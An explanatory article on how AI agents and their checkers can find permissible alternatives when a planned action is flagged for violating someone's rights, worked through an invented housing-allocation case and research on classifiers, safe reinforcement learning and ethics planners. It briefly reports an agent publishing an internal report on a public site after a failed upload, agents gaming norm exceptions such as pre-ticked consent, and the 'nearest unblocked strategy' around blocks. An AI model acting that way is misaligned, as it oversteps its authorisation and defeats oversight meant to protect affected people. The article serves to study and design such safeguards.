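# Finding an alternative when an AI system's proposed action is flagged for violating someone's rights

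## What a flagged action is and what an alternative must preserve

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions such as sending messages, querying databases, running commands and spending money. Some of the actions available to it would wrong someone, so developers often add a check that reviews planned actions before they run. If an action appears to violate a person's rights, the check flags it and stops it from running. There is usually nothing wrong with the goal itself, so a person or program then has to find another way to reach it. Work on how to do this comes from automated planning, machine learning, moral philosophy and anti-discrimination law.

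The *proposer* is the planner or model that suggests actions, including alternatives. The *checker* is the set of rules, program, second model or person that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. A *flag* is the checker's verdict, before an action is carried out, that the action appears to violate a right. An *alternative* is a different action or plan that the proposer or a person offers in place of the flagged one to serve at least part of the same goal.

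Take an invented case. A housing association (a non-profit landlord) asks an agent to allocate 12 vacant flats by the end of the month. There are 200 applicants. The agent proposes to read their medical records without their consent, in order to rank them by need, and the checker flags the proposal. Four options are then open:

- A: ask the applicants for consent.
- B: rank them by the need they have already declared.
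- C: infer who is ill from payments to pharmacies.
- D: stop, and hand the allocation over to a person.

### From proposal to response

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working version of this sequence. Claude Code is an agent that writes software, and in auto mode a second model, the classifier, replaces the human who would otherwise approve each step. Read-only commands and edits inside the project skip the classifier, which checks every other action before it runs. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, because Anthropic did not want the agent to persuade it to make a bad decision. When the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path rather than a way around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks a human.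 If no human is available, the process ends.

*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses a similar loop. Its checker allows an action, blocks it as unrelated to the task, or blocks it as unsafe. After a block, the agent proposes an alternative from the same state. Because the flagged action was never carried out, there is no damage to repair.

A system can respond to a flag in four ways: proceed, if the flag is mistaken or someone entitled to lift it does so; substitute another action, as in B and C; ask, as in A; or stop, as in D. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, suggest a rough order among these for a system that is unsure whether its plan is permissible. It should prefer solutions that people have approved before or that it has good reason to be confident about. Failing that, it should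 take an alternative that is permissible on any plausible reading, or ask humans for help. Doing nothing counts as such an alternative only where it is safe, which it may not be for an agent halfway through moving a patient's files.

### The cost of refusing and the risk of substituting

Stopping is often possible, but the main reason not to do it every time is that a flagged plan tends to contain a good deal that nobody objects to. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much legitimate work is lost under prompt injection, where an attacker hides a harmful instruction inside an otherwise legitimate task. They tested existing checkers that give allow-or-block verdicts. On average, these recognised 58.57% of the attacks. Among the recognised cases, the agent completed the user's legitimate task less than 2.31% of the time and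 fended off fewer than 37.26% of the attacks, so most of the legitimate work was lost without much gain in safety.

Sun and colleagues' own system, TRIAD, adds a third verdict, "update", to "proceed" and "refuse". An "update" comes with written feedback, which the agent uses to revise its plan before the checker reviews it again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The most informative comparison keeps this framework and swaps the checker inside it. With an older checker that turns a safety score into a yes or no, an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B refused in 94.63% of runs where the attack arrived through a tool's output, and completed the task in 0.59%. With the checker that Sun and colleagues trained to send plans back for revision, refusals fell to 13.90% and task success rose to 61.59%, while the attacker's success rate rose only from 4.24% to 6.05%. Attack success increased more for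 an agent built on GPT-5.1 with the attack placed in the user's own request. It more than doubled, from 8.41% to 17.40%, while task success rose from 8.19% to 72.38%.

These figures probably overstate how well substitution works as a remedy for rights violations. A planted instruction isn't part of the task, so the agent can remove it and carry on. In the housing case, the flagged step is the agent's own method of ranking people, so it has to be replaced with something else.

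False alarms are the other drawback of refusing. A checker's *false alarm rate* is the share of permissible actions that it blocks, and its *miss rate* is the share of violating actions that it lets through. Anthropic reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. If every false alarm ended the session, and if errors were independent, a run of 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of ending because of a false alarm (1 − 0.996^200). When the agent may try again, each false alarm leads to one retry instead.

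An agent searching for an alternative may find a worse action than the one it first proposed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent's fallback was to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The checker caught it. A technical failure prompted that search, but a flag also closes the first route and leads the agent to look for another way to the same end. Bajgar and Horenovsky call this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*, meaning the option most like a forbidden one that the prohibition does not cover. Option C may well be an example. A bad substitute does harm with the checker's approval, whereas a needless refusal wastes work.

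### What a right forbids

Whether a substitute is bad depends on what the right was protecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the standard definition of the relevant kind of right, a claim: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty *to A* to do it. The duty may be to refrain from an action. Each of the 200 applicants has a claim that the association not read their medical records, and the association owes this duty to each of them separately. Unlike a warning about a risky command, a rights flag involves a particular person who could complain about the action or give permission for it.

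Rights of this sort limit the means an agent may use to reach a goal. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) revived the idea in modern philosophy, called them side constraints on the pursuit of good consequences. Using the medical records might well produce the fairest ranking of the 200 applicants, but on Nozick's view that is irrelevant to whether the agent may read them. He also held that one may not violate a right even to reduce the total number of violations. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) retells his example, in which violating an innocent person's rights is forbidden even though it would prevent a mob from rampaging and violating the rights of many.

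For a system that searches over actions, let G(a) be how well action a serves the goal and V(a) the number of rights violations it leads to. One design picks the action with the highest G(a) − λV(a), where λ is the weight given to each violation. This design will choose a violating action if the goal is valuable enough. A system with a side constraint instead removes the violating actions first, then picks the action with the highest G(a) among the rest. A side constraint is a *hard constraint*, a condition every acceptable action must meet whatever the benefit of breaking it. Few philosophers would hold to it in every conceivable case. Thomas Nagel, who defends a view close to Nozick's, concedes that some evils are great enough to justify even torture or murder to prevent them, though the stakes in allocating 12 flats are far lower.

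*The Realm of Rights* (Thomson, 1990) distinguishes between *infringing* a claim, which means acting against it, and *violating* a claim, which means infringing it when one ought not to. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John is starving and eats a pie cooling on your window sill. He may have been right to, in which case he infringed your claim without violating it, but he still owes you an apology and, if he can manage it, compensation. Thomson adds that someone who is going to infringe a claim should first seek a release from it if there is time, as there may well be before an end-of-month deadline.

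Some philosophers, the specificationists, reject the distinction because they think a fully stated right already contains all its exceptions, so a justified act never conflicts with it. Thomson and Joel Feinberg reply that nobody could write out such a statement for even the simplest right. The difficulty of writing rules for a checker supports this reply. In practice, a checker can often detect an infringement, such as the use of records without consent, but lacks the facts to determine whether an emergency would excuse it. The agent proposing the action is poorly suited to make that judgement, which Bajgar and Horenovsky would leave to exceptions lawmakers have defined in advance or to a public authority with the standing to make it.

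*Waiver* is the right-holder's consent. Unlike justification, it makes an otherwise forbidden act permissible by ending the claim. An applicant who agrees to the reading of her records has no claim left for the reading to infringe, and no one owes her an apology afterwards. On Thomson's account, however, consent obtained by coercion or fraud gives no permission. She treats these as special cases of a wider condition, in which the person consenting has too few acceptable choices or too little information. Consent under that condition still counts unless the party receiving it is to blame for the condition. People who badly need a flat already have few choices, and the association did not cause that. But if it told them that those who keep their records private go to the bottom of the list, it would be to blame. Their consent would then give no permission, and option A would fail.

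Checkers also make mistakes about consent. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping what the user had authorised, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), for example, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. In Anthropic's cases, the user was at least the right person to ask. In the housing case, the user is the association, which cannot waive a claim that belongs to an applicant, so getting the user's approval does not remove the claim.

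### Negative rights as a minimum

The rights a checker enforces could be negative or positive. A negative right, such as the right against assault, entitles its holder to non-interference. A positive right entitles its holder to some good or service, such as welfare assistance. Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that every AI system should respect a core of negative human rights, including the rights to life, to property and not to suffer torture, and that positive rights should stay outside this core. One of their main reasons is that anyone can interfere with a person, so anyone can owe non-interference, whereas the state is the natural provider of a pension or health care. The other is that countries with very different moral traditions already protect life, bodily integrity and property, and can go on doing so without agreeing why.

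People can agree on a charter and still disagree about what it requires, because its words are abstract. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose deferring to courts, or to a body like a court, so that a behaviour accords with human rights if that body would judge that it does. Such a body asks which rights are relevant, whether the conduct interferes with them, and whether the interference is justified, which is Thomson's distinction in legal terms. Engineers could also train a checker on its rulings.

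They treat rights as constraints on the goal but allow for uncertainty, because almost every action carries some tiny risk to someone and a ban on all risk would forbid almost everything. If success is worth at most R, they suggest a penalty of R/p for an infringement. They describe p as the probability with which the system should respect the right, but the arithmetic works only if p is the risk of infringement one is willing to tolerate. A plan that infringes a right with probability q is then worth at most R − qR/p, which falls below zero, the value of doing nothing, once q exceeds p. This method requires the goal's value to be bounded, and they leave open whether that is true of every task.

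An obvious objection is that the distinction between negative and positive rights is too weak to rely on this heavily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two versions of it. Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein point out that someone must provide police and courts to enforce even a right against assault, so all rights are positive when understood as claims to enforcement. Henry Shue argues that securing subsistence may be as morally urgent as securing people against violence. Shue's argument is the stronger objection to Bajgar and Horenovsky, because they are discussing what a machine may do, not how to fund a police force. An agent that leaves all 12 flats empty interferes with nobody, but it fails people who need somewhere to live. Bajgar and Horenovsky can fairly reply that they offer a minimum, which designers must complete with a good positive goal. Much then depends on that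 goal and on whether the alternative still serves it.

### Three requirements

An acceptable alternative must serve the goal, respect the right behind the flag, and violate no other right. Leaving the flats empty fails the first requirement. If an alternative meets the goal only in part, someone has to decide whether that is enough, for example whether it is acceptable to let nine flats by the deadline, or all 12 a week late while consent forms come in.

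The second requirement concerns the right itself, which the flag's wording may describe badly. Suppose the flag reads "medical records accessed without consent". If the applicants' right is that the association not find out about their illnesses without their permission, then option C conflicts with that right even if nobody opens a medical record.

The third is easy to overlook because a checker's feedback usually concerns one fault, and an agent that revises its plan to fix that fault can shift the burden to someone else. It might ask applicants for consent and quietly drop everyone who declines. Or it might rank them by declared need and, for transparency, send all 200 the full list with names and circumstances. Handing the allocation to a person does not settle the matter either. A caseworker who takes over on the last day of the month, with the same applicants waiting and access to the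 same records, has the same duty not to open those records.

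## Finding what made the action impermissible

How to repair a flagged plan depends on what was wrong with it. The act may be wrong in itself, as forging an applicant's signature would be. The plan may harm someone, either as a means to its goal or as a side effect. The goal itself may be wrong, in which case finding another way to reach it is no improvement. Or the only problem may be that someone has not given consent.

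In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel turned several ethical principles into formal tests that can tell most of these faults apart. They test whole plans because an action that makes things worse for a while may be needed to reach a much better outcome.

### Five tests for a whole plan

In their model, a plan is a sequence of actions. Each action has preconditions and effects, and the effects make facts true or false. Some events, such as a tram rolling forward, happen by themselves at set times. Every action and every fact also has a moral value, which is negative if it is bad and positive if it is good. The person who builds the model chooses these values, and may give an action a value of zero even if its effects are bad. A plan passes the test of:

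- deontology, if every action in it has a value of zero or more, whatever the consequences;
- utilitarianism, if no state the agent could have reached has a higher total value than the plan's final state;
- do-no-harm, if every bad fact in the final state would still be true whichever of the plan's actions the agent had skipped;
- do-no-instrumental-harm, if no bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal (a fact is a means if deleting it from the effects of some of the actions or events would leave part of the goal unachieved);
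- double effect, if it passes deontology, its goal includes something good, its goal includes nothing bad, it passes do-no-instrumental-harm, and its final state has a total value above zero.

The tests can disagree about a plan with only one action. In the trolley problem, a tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one man. Lindner and colleagues give each death a value of −1 and each survival +1. The plan is to pull the lever, and the goal is for the five to survive.

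Applying do-no-harm means considering what happens without pulling the lever. The man on the side track then lives, so the plan caused his death and fails. Applying do-no-instrumental-harm means keeping the pull but removing the man's death from its consequences. The five still survive because diverting the tram saves them, so his death is not a means to the goal and the plan passes.

In a second version, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a footbridge so that his body stops the tram. Unless he ends up dead on the track, the tram kills the five, so this plan fails both tests. A rescuer could repair the lever plan by getting the man off the side track in time, since pulling the lever would then save the five without harming anyone. But keeping the big man on the footbridge would undo the rescue, so the rescuer would need an entirely different way to stop the tram.

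Utilitarianism permits both pulling the lever and pushing the man, since each ends with a total of 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing ends with 1 − 5 = −4. It is of little use for diagnosing a rights violation, because a plan can fail it without wronging anyone; failure shows only that a better outcome was available. Deontology permits pulling and forbids pushing, but only because Lindner and colleagues gave pulling a value of zero and pushing a value of −1, so it can identify a wrongful act only if someone has already labelled the act as wrong.

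Double effect gives the most detailed diagnosis, because a plan can fail any of five conditions. Pushing the man fails two, because the act is bad and his death is a means. Another condition is that the goal must include something good, so an agent that reformats a spreadsheet fails if the model treats a tidy spreadsheet as morally neutral. A checker that applied the test unchanged would raise many false alarms on office work.

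Whether an action meets the condition on total value also depends on the threshold. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, require the benefits to outweigh the harm "by a significant amount", whereas Lindner and colleagues require only a total above zero. Under either threshold, a benefit to one person can offset harm to another, so an agent could meet the condition by doing a stranger a favour that does nothing for the person whose right it infringed.

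Do-no-harm also has a loophole, because it considers only the final state. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, built a planner around the test and had to keep harmful partial plans in the search, since a later action might undo the harm. Ignoring harm that is later undone is reasonable for a robot that blocks a doorway for a minute. But suppose the housing agent reads the medical records, ranks the applicants and deletes its copies. If the bad fact in the model is "the association holds the records", the plan passes. Lindner and colleagues suggest fixing this by adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true.

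### How hard the tests are to compute

Checking a plan against deontology takes one pass through its actions. The do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm and double-effect tests are co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They are harder because two actions can cause a harm jointly or independently, so the checker may have to consider every combination of actions to leave out. A plan with 20 actions has 2^20 combinations, or just over a million.

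Testing one action at a time would take much less computation, but it can miss the cause of the harm. If the housing agent learns who is ill from both the medical records and the pharmacy payments, it will still know after skipping just one of them, so the harm disappears only when it skips both.

Checking a plan against utilitarianism is harder still. It is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself, because the checker has to rule out every better state the agent could have reached. Checking is just as hard for a rule that Lindner and colleagues take from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which a plan fails if it leaves in place a harm that another plan would have prevented. No plan passes this rule in either trolley case, so the agent has to choose between infringements.

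These are worst-case results, and a plan with six actions has only 64 combinations to check. To show that a plan fails the do-no-harm test, the checker has to find a set of actions whose omission removes the harm, and the repair should start with that set.

The do-no-instrumental-harm test depends on a good definition of "means". In an earlier version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues criticise Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's definition, which relies on the order of the actions. Their counterexample is a robot that announces tea, serves Bob and then serves Alice. Bob's wanting tea is a precondition for serving him, and the robot serves him before Alice, so under the older definition his wanting tea is a means to Alice having hers. A checker that used this definition could make an agent revise a step that its goal doesn't depend on.

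### Whose right is at stake

All these tests attach moral value to actions and facts, so they can locate a harm without identifying the person who has a complaint. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) proposes a principle of autonomy that compares the agent's action plans with those of each person affected, where an action plan is a rule of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) formulates the principle as a requirement that an agent not adopt an action plan that it is rationally bound to believe is inconsistent with another agent's ethical action plan, unless it has informed consent.

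Suppose agent a will do A₁ for reasons C₁, and person b will do A₂ for reasons C₂. The two plans are consistent if

◇P(A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬□P(C₁ ∧ C₂)

P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ means "a can rationally believe that" and □ means "a must believe, to be rational, that". So either a can believe that both actions could happen, or a can believe that the two sets of reasons could never apply together.

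For example, b plans to cross the street to a bus stop if no cars are coming. A car is coming that b has not noticed, and a pulls b back. The actions conflict, but a has not violated b's autonomy, because a acts on the fact that a car is coming and b's plan applies only when none is. If a pulls b back from an empty street, the plans are inconsistent and b has a complaint. Only someone whose plan is ethical can complain, so stopping a bicycle thief violates nobody's autonomy.

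Consent is one of the conditions in the other person's plan. Hooker and Kim imagine a system that tells a supervisor when a patient refuses medication, after which the patient loses some privileges. This policy is inconsistent with the plan of a patient who intends to refuse the medication and use the privileges anyway. If she gave informed consent to the policy when she was admitted, her plan already allows for the exception, so the two are consistent. They add that she must have understood the consequences and had realistic alternatives to consenting.

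The principle works well for coercion, injury and blocked choices, but poorly for privacy. If telling the supervisor doesn't harm the patient, Hooker and Kim find no violation even when she would rather the supervisor did not know, because "a preference is not an action plan". By the same reasoning, an association that secretly reads an applicant's medical records might not violate the principle, because it need not interfere with anything she plans to do, yet her right to keep those records private does not depend on her plans.

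Another of Hooker and Kim's principles might rule out the secret reading. It requires that an agent's reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. If every landlord ranked applicants by their medical records, patients might start exaggerating to their doctors, and the records would no longer measure need. Whether patients would do this is an empirical question. Even if they would, the practice would be wrong under this principle because it undermines itself, which is not what the applicants object to.

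### Matching the repair to the fault

| Fault | How to detect it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The act is wrong in itself | The plan fails deontology | Drop the act |
| Harm is a means to the goal | The plan fails do-no-instrumental-harm | Change the means |
| Harm is a side effect | The plan fails do-no-harm but passes do-no-instrumental-harm | Reduce the harm, and compensate the person for what remains |
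| Only consent is missing | The objection disappears if the right-holder freely agrees | Seek a waiver |
| The goal is wrong | The goal includes something bad | Refuse |

If the goal can be achieved without the act that violates someone's rights, the simplest repair is to drop that act. *How data protection law can prevent harm in the housing sector* (2023), published by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a resident who complained to his housing association about a neighbour. The association passed information about his health to a legal adviser who was assessing the complaint. The ICO found that the adviser did not need the health information for that assessment, so the association could have sent the same file without it.

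In the housing case, one way to find the fault is to change one part of the plan at a time. If the agent still ranks applicants but uses the need they have declared, the objection no longer applies. Nor does it apply if the agent reads the records after every applicant has freely agreed. The fault is therefore reading the records without consent, not ranking the applicants.

Lindner and colleagues' model can represent this fault because it allows conditional effects. Reading a record makes the fact "the association knows of an illness without permission" true only if the applicant has not consented. The distinction is harder to represent under deontology, where each action has one fixed value, so the modeller would have to treat reading with consent and reading without it as two different actions.

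This diagnosis points to option A, asking for consent. However, the ICO's guidance *When is consent appropriate?*, which is under review after a change in the law, gives an example where consent fails. A housing association wants to know about prospective tenants' criminal convictions and makes consent a condition of the tenancy. The ICO does not regard such consent as freely given, because applicants for social housing may have few other options. This is stricter than Thomson's account, because consent can fail even if the association is not to blame.

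The ICO does accept consent from people in a weak position when refusing has no negative consequences for them, as with a council's optional survey about its fitness centres. A ranking for 12 flats seems unlikely to meet that condition, because if the records can move applicants who consent up the list, those who decline can fall below them. LOTI's *Guide for local authorities on consent in data protection* (2025) also states that people must be able to withdraw consent and have the use of their data stop. Once a family has moved into a flat, an applicant who withdraws can no longer have her records taken out of the decision.

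UK law has other grounds for using health data, and one of them might make reading the applicants' records lawful. In Thomson's terms, that would at most justify the reading, and the applicants would still have their claim against it. Option B is the better repair because it changes the means, ranking applicants by declared need without reading their records. The ranking may be less accurate, since some people understate their need.

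Refusal is right when there is no permissible way to pursue the goal. If the association wanted the ranking in order to keep ill people out, using declared need would be just as wrong as using the records. A legitimate goal can also be unreachable by permissible means. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) builds an ethical principle into the planning model, for example by removing every bad action. If the restricted model has no plan that reaches the goal, the original model had no permissible one. This result covers only the actions in the model, so a person may still think of one the modeller left out.

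### What a flag should tell the proposer

Suppose the checker returns only the word "unsafe" for the housing plan. The agent might take this for a warning about data security and encrypt the medical records, but still commit the violation by reading them. Or it might conclude that ranking people by need is the problem and allocate the flats by lottery, which gives up a part of the plan that nobody objected to.

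A precise flag can also mislead if it is incomplete. Krarup and colleagues consider a plan with one good action and two bad ones, judged by deontology. Either bad action is a sufficient reason for the plan to be impermissible, so a checker that names just one is correct, but an agent that fixes only that one will produce another impermissible plan. Their system therefore also computes the smallest set that covers every sufficient reason, which here contains both bad actions. If the housing agent also intended to send all 200 applicants a list of names and illnesses, the flag should cover the list as well as the records.

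A useful flag therefore includes the right at stake, who holds it, which step infringes it and what would remove the objection. For the housing plan, it might read: "Step 1, opening the medical records, infringes each applicant's claim that the association not learn of her illnesses without her permission. The objection no longer applies to any applicant who agrees and would lose nothing by refusing. It also no longer applies if the ranking uses only information that applicants have already declared for this purpose." In a system like TRIAD, this could go in the written feedback that comes with an "update" verdict.

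Naming the right-holder also helps test whether the checker was correct to flag a rights violation. If the checker cannot identify whose right the plan infringes, even by a description such as "whoever is standing on the side track", it may have found a general risk instead. That risk may still be a good reason to change the plan.

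## Generating alternatives with an explicit model of actions and rules

A program can compute an alternative to a flagged action if it has a written rule and a model of each action's preconditions and effects, like the one Lindner and colleagues use. It can replace only the flagged action and keep the rest of the plan, or it can plan the whole task again with the rule as a constraint. Replacing one action is faster, which matters when a robot has a fraction of a second to react, but the new action may not create the conditions that later steps require.

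### Swapping a single action

Much of the work on swapping a flagged action for another comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some errors hurt people, so researchers place a checker between the learner and the world. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys the designs that give a hard safety guarantee and sorts them by whether they replace, project or mask the learner's actions.

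In all of them the checker is a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if it can prove action a safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. To do this, it typically works out every state the action could lead to, allowing for disturbances, and confirms that each is safe and leaves at least one further safe action, so it also rejects actions that are harmless now but could lead to a dead end. Its miss rate is zero if its model is right, but its false alarm rate can be high because it rejects any safe action that it cannot prove safe.

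Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital corridor can steer up to 10 degrees left or right, written as −10 to 10. People are standing along both walls, and the robot would hit someone if it steered more than 4 degrees either way. It proposes steering at 7 degrees.

*Replacement* carries out the proposed action *a* if φ(s, a) = 1. Otherwise, it carries out ψ(s), a substitute that the checker has verified. The substitute can be a fixed fallback, which in this example is steering straight ahead at 0, or a random value from the safe range of −4 to 4.

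*Projection* picks the safe action closest to the proposed one:

ã = argmin dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

The closest safe value to 7 is 4, so the robot passes as near to the people on that side as the checker allows.

*Masking* offers the learner only safe actions in the first place. For a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the full range A to fit inside the safe range A_φ:

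ã = (a − min A) × (max A_φ − min A_φ) / (max A − min A) + min A_φ

For the proposed action of 7, this gives 17 × 8/20 − 4 = 2.8. Rescaling also changes actions that were already safe, so a proposal of 3 becomes 1.2. The formula works only if both ranges have the same centre, so it would fail if people stood along only one wall.

When the options are separate actions, masking sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the others in proportion. Suppose the housing agent would read the medical records with probability 0.6, infer illness from pharmacy payments with probability 0.3 and use declared need with probability 0.1. If the checker rejects only reading the medical records, masking raises the pharmacy option to 0.75 and declared need to 0.25. Random replacement divides the 0.6 equally between the two remaining options, which raises them to 0.6 and 0.4. Either way,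 the pharmacy option becomes more likely than it was before the check, unless the rule also covers it.

Projection may be impossible here because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between reading a record and asking for consent. Even where distance can be measured, the closest permitted action may wrong the person in nearly the same way.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each run with ten random seeds. All three methods kept the system safe throughout, while the unchecked learners still broke the safety limits even after they had stopped improving. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left the optimiser with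 no solution. It also tended to leave the drone at the edge of the safe region, where fewer safe actions were available at the next step. Subtracting a small penalty from the reward at each intervention improved learning further.

These older results come from two small tasks, and Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on harder ones. The ranking may not hold for an agent that handles people's files, but the difficulty with projection probably will, because an agent that always takes the closest permitted option keeps getting into situations where few other options are permitted.

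The time needed to find a fixed fallback doesn't depend on the number of actions. Masking separate actions requires checking each one, so the time grows in proportion to their number. Shielding, a 2018 method by Alshiekh and colleagues, often needs fewer checks. The learner submits a ranked list of actions, and the checker runs the highest-ranked one that passes, or a random safe action if none does. Most of the computation usually goes into φ itself. Krasowski and colleagues report that one thorough way of computing the safe states becomes infeasible once more than four variables describe the system.

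### Rules with definitions and exceptions

Geometry can tell a robot how far it may steer. Rules about rights tend to have definitions and exceptions, such as "unless she has agreed". Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a *normative supervisor*, a module that applies such rules to a learning agent. It writes them in defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and "defeasible" means that a conclusion holds only if no exception or stronger rule defeats it. For the housing case, the rules might be:

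- ⇒ₒ ¬learn: the association must not learn of an applicant's illness.
- consent ⤳ₒ learn: if she has consented, it may.
- open →꜀ learn: opening her medical record counts as learning of her illness.

The plain arrow marks a rule without exceptions, the double arrow marks a rule that can have exceptions, and the wavy arrow marks an exception. The subscript o stands for rules about what ought to happen, and c for rules about what counts as what.

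At each step, the supervisor translates the facts of the current state into the logic, adds the rules and runs a theorem prover, which derives the forbidden actions. The supervisor removes them, and the agent takes the best remaining action. The prover's running time grows linearly with the size of the rule set. With the three rules above, the supervisor would block the agent from opening the record of an applicant who has not consented. But it would let the agent infer her illness from pharmacy payments until someone added a rule that inferring an illness also counts as learning of it.

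The supervisor needs only labels for the facts that hold now, not a model of how the world will change. This makes it easy to attach to an agent, but it can't predict when an action will lead to a situation where every available action breaks a rule. In that situation, it scores each action by how much of the rule set the action violates and offers the agent only the lowest-scoring ones. This is a crude measure of how badly an action wrongs someone, because an action that breaks one grave rule could score lower than one that breaks two trivial rules.

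Neufeld tested the approach on a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player can earn extra points by eating a ghost that has turned blue. The rules required Pac-Man to be benevolent. They also stated that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and that eating a person counts as not being benevolent. The supervisor filtered some agents' actions during play, while other agents had learned with a penalty for each forbidden action. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000.

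| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Filter only | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Penalties in training only | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Penalties and filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter alone stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy that relied on eating ghosts. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that reaches a road, learns that it is private and has to turn back, when it could have chosen another route from the start. With penalties alone, the agent still committed about one violation every seven games. The agent with both did best on every measure except ghosts eaten. It ate one ghost in 1,000 games, when it collided with the ghost just as it ate the pellet that turns ghosts blue.

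Neufeld's training method handles badly what logicians call *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which are duties that arise only when someone breaks another duty. These matter for rights because, on Thomson's account, someone who infringes a claim may still owe an apology or compensation. Suppose an agent ought to ask applicants for consent and, if it doesn't, ought at least to tell them what it is doing. If it didn't ask, it would receive the same penalty whether or not it told them, so the penalties wouldn't teach it to tell them.

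An agent can also exploit exceptions. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, studies "norm avoidance", in which a learning agent games the norms instead of following them. In some of the test cases, the agent itself creates the condition that defeats the norm. In the housing case, a rule that no longer applies once an applicant consents gives the agent a reason to obtain anything its model will accept as consent, such as a pre-ticked box on the form.

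### What a local swap can break

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested agents that revise an assigned task for moral reasons while carrying it out. One of their rules, the deontic repair rule, replaces a single step without replanning. The agent holds a list of steps [t_a, t₂, …, t_n] and is about to take action a in state s. If another available action b leads to a state that ranks higher under the norms, written b(s) ≻ a(s), the agent replaces t_a with t_b and keeps the later steps, giving [t_b, t₂, …, t_n].

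The rule doesn't check whether the later steps still work. Suppose the housing agent's list is "open the medical records, rank the applicants by diagnosis, offer the flats". Replacing the first step with "open the declared-need forms" satisfies the norm, but the agent then has no diagnoses to rank the applicants by. A local swap is safest when the later steps don't depend on what the flagged step produced.

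Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran five agents on 1,000 random search-and-rescue maps. On each map, a user assigns the agent one of five victims to rescue before a deadline. The agent can carry two people and may come across other victims on the way. The norm is to stay out of hazard zones. It limits the means the agent may use in the same way a person's right would, though it isn't itself a right. The table shows how often each agent completed the assigned rescue when crossing a hazard zone took no extra time.

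| Agent | Diverts to other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Checks that the assigned rescue is still possible | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

Complying with the rules lowered the deontic agent's rescue completion rate on these maps by about 19 percentage points compared with the amoral agent's. When Muñoz-Avila and colleagues made each hazard cell take six units of time instead of one, the deontic agent completed more of its assigned rescues than the amoral agent, 81.3% versus 72.6%, because the forbidden route was now often the slower one.

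The utilitarian-deontic agent never entered a hazard zone and accepted a diversion only if it raised its utility score. Yet it failed to save its assigned victim about half the time because of how it scored diversions. The agent gains 50 points for each person it is carrying and loses 100 for each death and one for each unit of time. It compares its current score with its projected score just after picking up the extra victim, so a diversion of five moves looks like a gain of 50 − 5 = 45 points. If the assigned victim's deadline expires after that pickup, while the agent is still on the longer route, the comparison omits the 100-point loss.

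Before it diverts, the dutiful agent also checks whether it can still reach the assigned victim in time. With this test, it completed as many assigned rescues as the deontic agent and rescued more people in total than the utilitarian-deontic agent, an average of 1.540 per map against 1.361. The same test would suit any system that swaps actions, since it takes much less work than making a new plan. However, someone has to write the test for the tasks in each new setting, as Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say of all their repair rules.

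### Planning the whole task again

A planner that starts again can choose later steps that fit the new step. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) showed how to do this with two kinds of condition. A plan satisfies *dont-disturb*(C) if everything C describes that was true at the start is still true after every step. It satisfies *restore*(C) if those things are true at the end, except where the goal requires otherwise. Dont-disturb conditions take priority over the goal, which takes priority over restore conditions. If the only way to free disk space is to delete irreplaceable files that a dont-disturb condition protects, the agent must refuse.

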